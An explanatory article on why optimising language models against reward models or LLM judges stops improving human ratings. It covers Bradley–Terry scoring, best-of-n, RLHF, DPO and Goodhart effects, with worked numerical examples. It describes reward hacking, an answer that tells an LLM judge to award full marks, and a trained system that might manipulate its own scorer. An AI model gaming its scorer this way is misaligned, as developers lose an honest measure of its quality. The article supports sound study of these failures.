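# When optimising an automatic score stops improving human ratings

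## How human ratings become an automatic score, and how systems are optimised against it

A language model writes by drawing words from a probability distribution, so one prompt can lead to many different outputs, some much better than others. A computer has no rule for telling which of two summaries or pieces of advice is better, so developers ask people to read the outputs and judge them. Developers want to raise these human ratings.

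People are too slow and too expensive to rate everything, so developers usually collect a limited sample of human ratings, fit a scorer that predicts them (a form of distillation), and then improve the system against the scorer's output, called the proxy score. In an early experiment at OpenAI, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gathered 5,000 human judgements for a simple task and 60,000 for a harder one, while an automatic scorer graded the two million outputs their model produced per training run. Optimising against the proxy score improves human ratings at first, but if the developer keeps going, the proxy score can keep rising while human ratings level off or fall.

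### Ratings and win rates

Most ratings are choices between outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues showed four outputs at a time so that labelers could judge more outputs for each prompt they read. They had first asked for absolute scores, but found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently.

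Raters can instead grade each output on a scale. Stiennon and colleagues also had labelers grade summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with written guidance on what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant. Unlike a choice between two outputs, a grade can show that the better one is still poor.

Raters' choices give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system's output to another's. In the Reddit experiment, labelers preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human feedback to the ones the posters had written themselves 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A win rate means little unless the opponent is known, because 50% only shows parity with that opponent. The opponent can also vary. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues,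 2023) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots, vote for the better reply and then learn the chatbots' names. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month.

### From choices to a number

To get from choices to a score, one needs a rule that links the two. The popular one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Each output has a score $r$, and the chance that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 is

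$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a win rate of 50%. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%; a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Each further point adds less, because the win rate cannot exceed 100% however large the difference grows. Some flattening of the win rate is therefore expected even when the scorer works correctly.

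The formula uses only the difference between two outputs' scores. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention (Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries). The model also ranks all outputs on a single scale, so if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores will reproduce their choices.

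A reward model is a neural network that supplies the $r$. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model already trained to summarise: they added a final layer that outputs one number and trained the result on the comparisons. The training minimises a pairwise logistic loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output that the person chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the choice the person actually made. If the chosen output scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31; if the two tie, 0.69; if the chosen output scores 1 point lower, 1.31. Training shifts the scores to bring the average down. The loss has no term for outputs that nobody compared, and for those the score is an extrapolation.

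### LLM judges and benchmarks

The other common scorer is an LLM judge, a large language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade outputs. It needs no separate fitting, but it reflects human preferences through its earlier training, which often used human ratings. Zheng and colleagues describe pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks one of two answers or declares a tie, and single-answer grading; the prompt may also include a reference solution. In their 2023 tests, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, but the judges they tested are now long out of date.

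The same tests showed systematic errors. When GPT-4 judged two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The proposed remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times. Another test padded 23 answers that contained lists by restating the list items, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2.

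*JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, distinguishes pairwise judges, which receive both outputs together, from reward models, which score each output separately, with the higher score winning. A reward model can rank a thousand candidates with a thousand evaluations, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

Either scorer becomes a benchmark once someone fixes a set of prompts. The system under test answers all of them, the scorer grades each answer, and the result is the average grade. MT-bench, which Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand, has 80 questions with follow-ups in eight categories, including writing, maths and roleplay. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard as a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena, with a GPT-4 judge comparing each answer to one from a fixed baseline model. Its main score is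 therefore a win rate decided by a model instead of human raters. Developers also use LLM judges for training, as *FairJudge* (2026) notes, so a system may be trained with a scorer that closely resembles the one that later grades it.

### Ways of climbing the score

The simplest method is best-of-n. The developer draws n outputs from the base model (the system before any optimisation against the score), scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no training, but the model must generate n outputs for every answer.

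Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces an output, the scorer grades it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The cycle then repeats many thousands of times. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model, so that the quantity they maximise is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

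Here $\pi$ is the probability of the output under the system being trained, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the base model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the system from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution: the best possible system gives each output its base-model probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Turned round, this expresses the score in terms of the system,

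$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. This leaves the reward-model loss from above with the log-ratio in place of $r$, and the developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons. In DPO, the log-ratio is still an implicit reward model, fitted to the same finite set of choices and open to the same kinds of error.

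A developer can also optimise against a score without using it to train the model. Suppose a team writes twenty versions of the standing instructions that precede every user's message, or saves twenty copies of a model at different points in training (checkpoints), then runs a benchmark on each and ships the winner. This is best-of-20 over whole systems. It applies milder pressure than best-of-n on outputs because the team picks once instead of for every prompt, but the team is still optimising against the benchmark.

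### Measuring how far a system has moved

The drift in the penalty term has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the optimised system and its probability under the base model, with outputs drawn from the optimised system. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical systems are 0 nats apart. A system that produced only a tenth of the base model's outputs, in their original proportions, would make each of them ten times more probable, so its divergence would be $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

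For best-of-n there is a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the derivation is short; *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) does it in one integral. Let $u$ be the fraction of base-model outputs that score below a given output. For an ordinary draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

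$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, the divergence is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats, the same as for a system restricted to roughly 16% of the base model's outputs. The divergence grows slowly while the compute required grows in proportion to n, so 512 drafts reach only 5.2 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Picking the best of any number of drafts can never move this model more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from its original distribution, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. For longer texts, where the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the drafts, the bound is close to the true value.

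KL divergence works well for controlling the amount of optimisation within one method, but it is a poor way to compare different methods. The larger of the two final models that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had a KL divergence of 14 nats from its starting point, far more than they reached with best-of-n, yet they found that the two methods gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, likewise found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

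### Goodhart's law and the three courses of human ratings

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats the base model at most n/(n+1) of the time. Among n + 1 independent draws, each is equally likely to score highest, so a single new draw beats the other n once in n + 1 times. For n = 16, the limit is 94%. This win rate is measured by the proxy score, so people may not prefer the winner.

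In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. Gao and colleagues apply the law to reward models, and use the word overoptimisation for the stage at which optimising the proxy further damages the true objective. To detect that stage, an experimenter needs a gold score, a second measure that is treated as the truth. It may come from real human ratings or from a simulated rater, a large fixed model used in place of human raters.

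As the proxy score rises, human ratings can rise, level off or fall. They rise as long as higher-scoring outputs are also the ones people like better. They level off when the remaining differences in score are unrelated to what people prefer, so that people like the outputs selected by score no better than a random selection. They fall when the highest-scoring outputs share a fault that the scorer rewards and people dislike, as in the small example of the padded lists. The adage applies equally to a plateau and a decline, but these have different causes and call for different remedies.

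How the ratings change depends on how well the scorer agrees with people on the outputs that optimisation selects, but developers usually measure agreement on ordinary outputs. Ziegler and colleagues noted early that a reward model trained on the base model's outputs has to grade a system whose outputs have since changed. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on both kinds of output. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each scorer, or a second labeler, agreed with a labeler. ROUGE is an older automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one.

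| Agreement with a labeler | Pairs from the model before optimisation | Pairs from the optimised model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| A second labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |

ROUGE dropped to chance level. The reward model lost about 7 points, but people also agreed less with one another on the optimised summaries (60.4%, with a standard error of nearly 6 points), so much of the loss may only mean that the pairs were harder to tell apart. The reward model's training data also included summaries from earlier optimised models, so a scorer fitted only to base-model outputs might well have done worse.

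Even a scorer with a good figure in the right-hand column could overrate all of one system's outputs by the same amount. Both summaries in each pair came from the same system, so the scorer would still rank them correctly against each other. Detecting this error requires showing people optimised outputs next to outputs from another source.

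## Why selecting on an imperfect score stops paying

If a scorer gives every answer to a prompt 5 points too many, best-of-n still picks the same answer. Under the penalised objective, the extra points multiply every answer's probability by the same factor, $e^{5/\beta}$, which cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1. The offset can differ from prompt to prompt, since answers are compared only with others to the same prompt. It would mislead only someone who treated the average score as an accurate measure of quality.

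Errors start to matter when they differ between answers to the same prompt. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four effects:

- regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score's favour;
- extremal: selection reaches outputs for which the old relation between score and quality no longer holds;
- causal: the optimiser raises the score by a route that bypasses quality;
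- adversarial: another party with its own goals exploits the score.

The effects often occur together, but they do different things to human ratings.

### Regressional: noise in the score

Write $G$ for an output's true quality, as the gold score would measure it, and $M$ for its proxy score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise. An output with a high $M$ probably has a high $G$, but it probably also has a high $\varepsilon$. If $G$ is normal too and independent of the noise, the expected gold score given the proxy score is

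$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mu_G + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m - \mu_M)$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_M$ are the averages of quality and score, and $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of quality and noise. The fraction is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. For every point by which an output's score exceeds the average, one should expect only that fraction of a point in quality.

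Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality and independent noise, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest score among 16 drafts averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Quality accounts for half of the score's variance, so on average it contributes 1.25 of the winning score, and noise contributes the rest. Selecting the draft with the highest quality instead would give an average quality of 1.77.

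| Drafts | Gain in proxy score | True gain | True gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With the noisy scorer, a developer needs 100 drafts to get the result a perfect scorer gets with 16. The proxy score's overestimate also grows, from 0.73 points at 4 drafts to 2.29 at 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

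The true gain nevertheless never falls. The fraction in the formula is positive and is the same at every score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. The true gain is the perfect scorer's gain multiplied by the correlation between score and quality (0.71 here), so the two rise together. The perfect scorer's gain slows in the same way, so noise has little to do with the slowing.

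Human ratings truly plateau only when the scorer can detect no further improvement. For example, a scorer might detect only whether a summary contains a factual error, while the base model avoids such errors half the time. With 4 drafts, the chance that at least one is error-free is 94%, and with 7 it is 99%. After that, extra drafts bring no improvement that the scorer can detect. If people also care about other qualities, such as style or coverage, generating more drafts still won't raise their ratings.

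*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes the regressional effect as the one that seems easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. The formula above is that correction. It gives an unbiased forecast of the winner's quality, but in this model it does not change the winner, because halving every score preserves their order. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others and the developer knows which. If quality is standard normal, a score of 3 with noise of variance 1 gives a quality forecast of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with noise of variance 0.25 gives 2.0, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

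### Noise with heavy tails

The claim that noise never reverses the gain holds for normal noise but fails for noise that is usually small and occasionally enormous. Suppose quality is standard normal and the scorer is exact, except that for one output in a thousand, regardless of quality, it malfunctions and adds a random amount of up to a million points. With 16 drafts, a malfunction is unlikely and the average true gain is 1.74. With 100 drafts, the gain is 2.27. With 1,000 drafts, the chance of at least one malfunction is 63%, and an output with a wrong score almost always wins, so the gain drops to 1.19. With 3,000 drafts, it drops to 0.18, because the winner is nearly always an output whose score was inflated by a malfunction, and such an output is on average about as good as a random draw from the base model.

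A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Under the same independence assumption, average quality instead grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough (as a normal tail is) and quality has no upper limit.

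The KL penalty gives little protection when the score's error has a heavy tail. If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1, only one output in $10^{18}$ has an error above a million. A system that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise writes like the base model, has an average score about 15,000 points higher than the base model's, at a divergence of 0.36 nats. If the error were standard normal, the same divergence could raise its average by at most 0.85 points. Kwa and colleagues show that with a heavy enough tail, the score can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero. Training may not find such a system, and they think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow.

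El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They too prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. An automated search for strings with extreme scores found none that would raise the score much. A system that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points while moving more than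 13 nats from its base model. Both reward models are small and now old, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

The theory predicts no decline if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues measured declines against a simulated rater. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. They don't rule out that a better search would find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiment had them.

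They also give an example in which dependence does damage although the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. Quality is again standard normal. The scorer is exact for outputs with a quality above 1 or below −1, but for the mediocre ones in between it adds noise with mean 0 and variance 4. Outputs that score at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74. Outputs that score at least 3 average only 0.34, because 97% of them are mediocre outputs with lucky scores. With an exact scorer, outputs above the same threshold would average 3.28. (The paper gives the limit for ever higher thresholds as 0. It is in fact 1, since the better mediocre outputs need less luck, but this is still a ceiling that an exact scorer does not have.)

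### Extremal: outputs unlike those the raters saw

The extremal effect can make ratings lower than they were before optimisation. Suppose an answer's true quality is $6L - L^2$, where $L$ is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 300 words, because the answer explains more, and then falls, because the extra words bore the reader. Suppose also that the raters saw only answers of 100 to 200 words, and that the developer fitted the line $2 + 3L$ to their ratings.

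| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

Between 100 and 200 words, the score is never off by more than 0.25 points, so a test on answers like those the raters saw would find almost no error. At 300 words the score is 2 points too high, and at 600 it is 20 points too high. An optimiser that lengthens the answers improves them until they reach 300 words. Beyond that it makes them worse, and by 600 words they are worse than the shortest answers the raters saw, although the score has kept rising by 3 points per hundred words. These numbers are invented; measured effects of length come later.

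Manheim and Garrabrant call this case model insufficiency, where the true relation is the same everywhere but the fitted one is too simple, and the error goes unnoticed within the observed range. They contrast it with a change in regime, where the relation itself is different outside the observed range, so even a correct fit within that range fails elsewhere. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

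The base model may already produce the bad outputs that optimisation makes common, but too rarely for them to affect any average. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, constructs an example with three possible responses, here called A, B and C. Their true qualities, which he defines as the probability of being acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The base model produces A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward. The feature's value is 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C, so C gets the highest score, 0.64, compared with 0.62 for A and 0.48 for B.

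This looks like a good scorer on the base model's outputs. Its correlation with quality is 0.88. It correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different responses, because most of these pairs consist of an A and a B.

Optimisation multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.05$, C gains on A by a factor of $e^{0.02/0.05}$, or 1.49, while A gains on B by a factor of $e^{0.14/0.05}$, or 16. Nearly all of B's share goes to A, and average quality rises. With the penalty ten times weaker ($\beta = 0.005$), B has almost no probability left, and C gains on A by a factor of $e^{4}$, or 55. C therefore becomes more likely than A, even though it started out 25 times rarer.

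| | Base model | β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (quality 0.9) | 49% | 89.2% | 31.0% |
| Probability of B (quality 0.6) | 49% | 5.4% | below 0.1% |
| Probability of C (quality 0.4) | 2% | 5.4% | 69.0% |
| Average proxy score | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.634 |
| Average true quality | 0.743 | 0.857 | 0.555 |
| KL divergence in nats | 0 | 0.47 | 2.30 |

Average quality peaks at about 0.86, near $\beta = 0.035$, and drops below its starting value once $\beta$ is below about 0.008. As $\beta$ approaches zero, average quality approaches 0.4, the quality of the worst response. The scorer's accuracy also falls sharply, even though the scorer itself doesn't change. At $\beta = 0.005$, almost every pair of different responses consists of an A and a C, and the scorer gets all of those pairs wrong.

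Best-of-n shows the same pattern because it selects C whenever C is among the drafts. Average quality is highest at 4 drafts (0.844). With 100 drafts, C is among them 87% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.466.

All the scores in this example lie between 0 and 1, so their errors cannot be heavy-tailed. An LLM judge that grades from 1 to 10 cannot produce heavy-tailed errors either, but it can still give its highest grade to the wrong kind of answer.

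### Causal: raising the score without raising quality

So far the optimiser has only chosen among outputs or shifted probability between them. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "causal effect" only for interventions, in which someone changes what the score depends on and so breaks the score's link with quality. They distinguish three cases by where the intervention happens.

Optimisation can change something that affects both the score and the human ratings. For example, if two tests both depend partly on skill at taking tests, a teacher who trains this skill raises both results. The skill then explains less of the difference between pupils' results, so one result predicts the other less accurately, and selecting further on it achieves less. The training may still leave the pupils better off.

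Optimisation can raise a score by changing an intermediate step between good work and the score. Suppose careful research leads to citations, and a scorer rewards citations. A model that learns to add citations without doing the research scores higher, but its answers are no better founded than before.

It can also act on the score directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. With an LLM judge, the equivalent would be an answer that contains an instruction to award full marks.

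Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate the causal effect in reward models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like the regressional effect in an experiment. That is plausible if the extra words are harmless, because the score rises while ratings stay level. If people dislike the padding, ratings fall, and the effect is hard to distinguish from the extremal one.

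The optimisation method probably matters here. Best-of-n chooses among texts that the base model would have written anyway, and the longer ones may well be longer because they contain more content. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so it can make answers longer without adding content.

### Adversarial: other parties with their own goals

In the adversarial effect, another party knows which measure the regulator (here, the developer) will use and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the regulator will choose by $G + X$, where $X$ is an irrelevant component of the measure. The other party selects beforehand, putting forward candidates that serve its own ends and also have a high $X$, so the regulator's choice favours those ends. A company does this if it enters a public benchmark with whichever version of its system best suits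 the judge's known preferences.

In the second version, the regulator's own reward gives the other party an incentive to pursue the measure. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them.

An adversary causes the regressional, extremal and causal effects on purpose, so the mathematics is the same, but rare scoring errors matter more. A scorer with a few errors that each affect one output in a million can have an excellent record on ordinary outputs. Random draws from the base model rarely hit those errors, whereas an adversary searches for them.

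The system being trained could itself be the adversary if it were able to manipulate its scorer. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this, because their models were not powerful enough to use such strategies. They warned in 2022 that their fitted curves might break down for models powerful enough to do so.

### The conditions for a rise, a plateau and a fall

For best-of-n, all these cases fit into one picture. Line up the base model's outputs for a prompt by proxy score, and let $u$ again be the fraction of them that score below a given output. The winner among $n$ drafts has density $n u^{n-1}$, so if $q(u)$ is the average true quality at position $u$, the winner's expected quality is

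$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The outcome depends entirely on the shape of $q$.

If $q$ never decreases, average quality never declines as the developer takes more drafts. The chance that the winner lies beyond any given position $u$ is $1 - u^n$, which grows with $n$, so extra drafts move the winner towards outputs that are on average at least as good. A very noisy scorer can still meet this condition, for example if its noise is independent and normal. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the outputs. If $q$ rises and then levels off, so do ratings. If the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them, ratings must eventually fall from their peak, because with enough drafts the winner is almost always one of those highest-scoring outputs.

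The first extra draft depends on something else. The gain of best-of-2 over a single draw is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(2u - 1)\, du$$

which is twice the covariance between position and quality over all the base model's outputs. A developer who checks that score and quality go together on ordinary outputs has therefore learned whether it pays to start optimising. Where the process ends depends on $q$ near 1, about which an ordinary sample contains very little.

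Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as optimisation gets stronger: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking), or decline from the start. They link each pattern to the slope of $q$ at the two ends of the line. For example, reward hacking goes with a $q$ that rises at the bottom and falls at the top, while steady improvement requires that $q$ not fall at either end.

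Their theorem states that quality changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the malfunction in the scorer above always adds exactly 100 points, the affected outputs rank above all the others, in order of their true quality. The average true gain falls from 2.27 with 100 drafts to 0.89 with 3,000, then rises to 2.50 with 100,000, because about a hundred drafts now get the bonus and the best of them is selected. Capping quality at ±10 would make the example bounded without noticeably changing these figures. The theorem's conclusion holds if $q$ changes direction at most once, which may often be a fair assumption, though a developer cannot confirm it from the proxy score alone.

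Khalaf and colleagues also constructed a case in which the average true score of the selected draft rose with the number of drafts and then fell. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and set the true score equal to the proxy score, except in a top slice, where they made the true score fall as the proxy score rose. Even when the slice held only the top 5% of responses, a milder selection rule, which sometimes passes over the top-scoring draft, did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from around 50 drafts onwards. With 50 drafts, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls in the top 5%.

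The same rise and fall occurs with a scorer that nobody has tampered with. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the fall cannot come from raters changing their minds.

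## The measured curve with a simulated rater

Tracking human ratings as they rise and then fall takes many comparisons, because the differences are small and have to be measured at many points. Gao and colleagues instead used a simulated rater, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system.

The rest of the set-up copied the usual pipeline. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters was first trained on human-written demonstrations, then generated pairs of answers to the same prompts. The simulated rater scored each answer, and the experimenters always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. Drawing the labels at random in proportion to the scores had given noisier results. They held back a tenth of the 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion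 parameters on the rest. They then optimised the language model against each proxy, recording the gold score throughout. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the base model averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

They optimised with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. Best-of-n used up to 60,000 drafts per prompt, and averaging over subsets of those drafts also gave the expected result for every smaller n. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. Under both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

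The curve appears only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 drafts, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 drafts it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 3,000 drafts it picked an answer that scored 0.27.

### Two formulas and their peaks

For small changes to a system, KL divergence grows with the square of the size of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$, the average gold gain over the base model followed

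$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and from proxy to proxy, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.

A theoretical argument suggests that the gain should at first be roughly proportional to $d$. If the base model's gold scores are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, a standard inequality shows that any system's gain is at most $D_{KL}/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The lowest of these limits is $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{KL}}$, or about $1.41\,\sigma d$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this argument in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to account for the early part of the 2022 curve.

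The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the 2022 paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, $\alpha/2\beta$, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence of the peak.

An invented case with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ gives a feeling for the shape.

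| Drafts | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Sixteen drafts achieve 90% of the greatest possible gain, and generating nearly seven times as many drafts as the peak requires loses only 5% of that gain. A modest sample of human ratings would probably miss so small a loss. The last row lies far beyond anything the experimenters measured. The formula must also fail at some number of drafts, because the score it predicts falls without limit, while best-of-n can never do worse than the base model's worst output.

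For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. It reaches zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence, so the decline is more drawn out than under best-of-n. The formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, which cannot be right. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1 + d)$ would fix this, but that version predicted the later part of the curve much worse.

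Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts (about 6 nats), then extended the experiment to 60,000 drafts (about 10 nats) and found that the formula still held. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of the runs and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the whole curve when they chose it. Neither formula described the proxy scores satisfactorily.

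Noise that is independent of quality can explain the fall only if its tails are heavy. When quality has an upper limit, exponential tails are the dividing line, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that with such tails the gain levels off at a plateau. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to the extremal effect and used $\beta$ as a rough measure of it. They attributed the shortfall of $\alpha$ below the slope of the proxy score to regressional error. This interpretation is consistent with the finding that larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, but no experiment separated the two effects.

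### What moved the curve

A larger proxy raised the peak. With the labels and the language model held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ affect the peak strongly because $\beta$ is in the exponent of the formula for its location. With $\alpha = 1$, again an invented value, lowering $\beta$ from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

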